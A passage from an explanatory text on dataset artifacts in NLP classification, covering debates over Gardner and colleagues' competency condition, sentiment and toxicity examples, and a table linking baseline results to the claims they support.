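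Eisenstein also shows how unrealistic perfect balance would be. Suppose reviewers use negation in 10% of sentences, whatever their opinion. A positive adjective then appears in 90% of positive sentences ("it was amazing") and 10% of negative ones ("it wasn't amazing"), so 90% of the sentences containing one are positive. This imbalance comes from how people write, not from a flaw in data collection. The adjective would be uninformative only if people negated half of their sentences.

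Schwartz and Stanovsky add that balancing single words wouldn't be enough anyway. They give a training set of four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a model can memorize the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. A bag-of-words model can also label every review correctly, since no two reviews have the same words. So meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a bag-of-features baseline will fail.

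One could go on to balance pairs of words, then groups of three. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that some correlations are worth learning as defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows this will interpret most stories about gifts correctly. They don't settle whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the shortcuts but leaves enough to learn.

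Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is just to classify the sentiment of film reviews, but they object to treating success on such reviews as proof of understanding. If classification is the goal, a tie with word counts is a reason to use the word-count model, which takes less compute. A balanced test set, or pairs of original and edited reviews, would provide much better evidence for the claim that a model understands negation.

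Even stop words may give a sentiment model some legitimate information. The standard list that Liusie and colleagues used in their experiment includes "not", "no" and "very", which affect sentiment. Removing those words from the list and repeating the test would give a cleaner result.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. A slur occurs in 200 comments, 90% of them toxic, and the name of a religious group occurs in 2,000, 60% of them toxic. The z-scores are 11.3 and 8.9, so the test flags both words as artifacts. But replacing the slur with a neutral word will often change whether a comment is toxic, while replacing one group's name with another's rarely should. A toxicity filter should therefore respond to the slur but not to the group's name, and it shouldn't flag someone who quotes the slur to report abuse.

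To meet the competency condition, half of the comments containing the slur would have to be harmless. Such a dataset would be good for testing whether a model can distinguish an insult from a report of one, but poor for training a filter on a platform where nearly all uses of the word are insults, because the filter could not learn to use the word alone as evidence of an insult. The replies to Gardner and colleagues are therefore right about most practical uses, and the condition is best suited to test sets for claims about how words combine.

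When a word-count baseline scores well on a toxicity dataset, training it once without group names and once without slurs would show how much of its score depends on each. If most of the score disappears when the group names are removed, the dataset has a problem that a tie alone wouldn't reveal.

### From result to claim

| Result | What one may claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence interval is too wide to call a tie or a meaningful gap | Neither model is established as better by enough to matter | Test on more items |
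| Tie | The benchmark gives no reason to credit the model with using the structure | Measure the overlap of errors and try changed pairs |
| Tie, and the trained model keeps its score on shuffled inputs | The model depends little on order for these items | Decide whether the task should require order, and test on new data |
| Tie, but the model does well on changed pairs with identical counts | The model can use the structure, though the benchmark doesn't require it | Report the changed-pair score as the evidence |
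| Gap | The model has some advantage over this baseline | Retrain the same model without the structure and strengthen the baseline |
| Gap that survives both of those controls | The structure probably helps on this dataset | Use changed pairs and new sources to check for a shortcut that uses structure |
| Baseline no better than the label prior | This baseline found no usable cue | Try other parts of the input, combinations of features, other classifiers and more labels |
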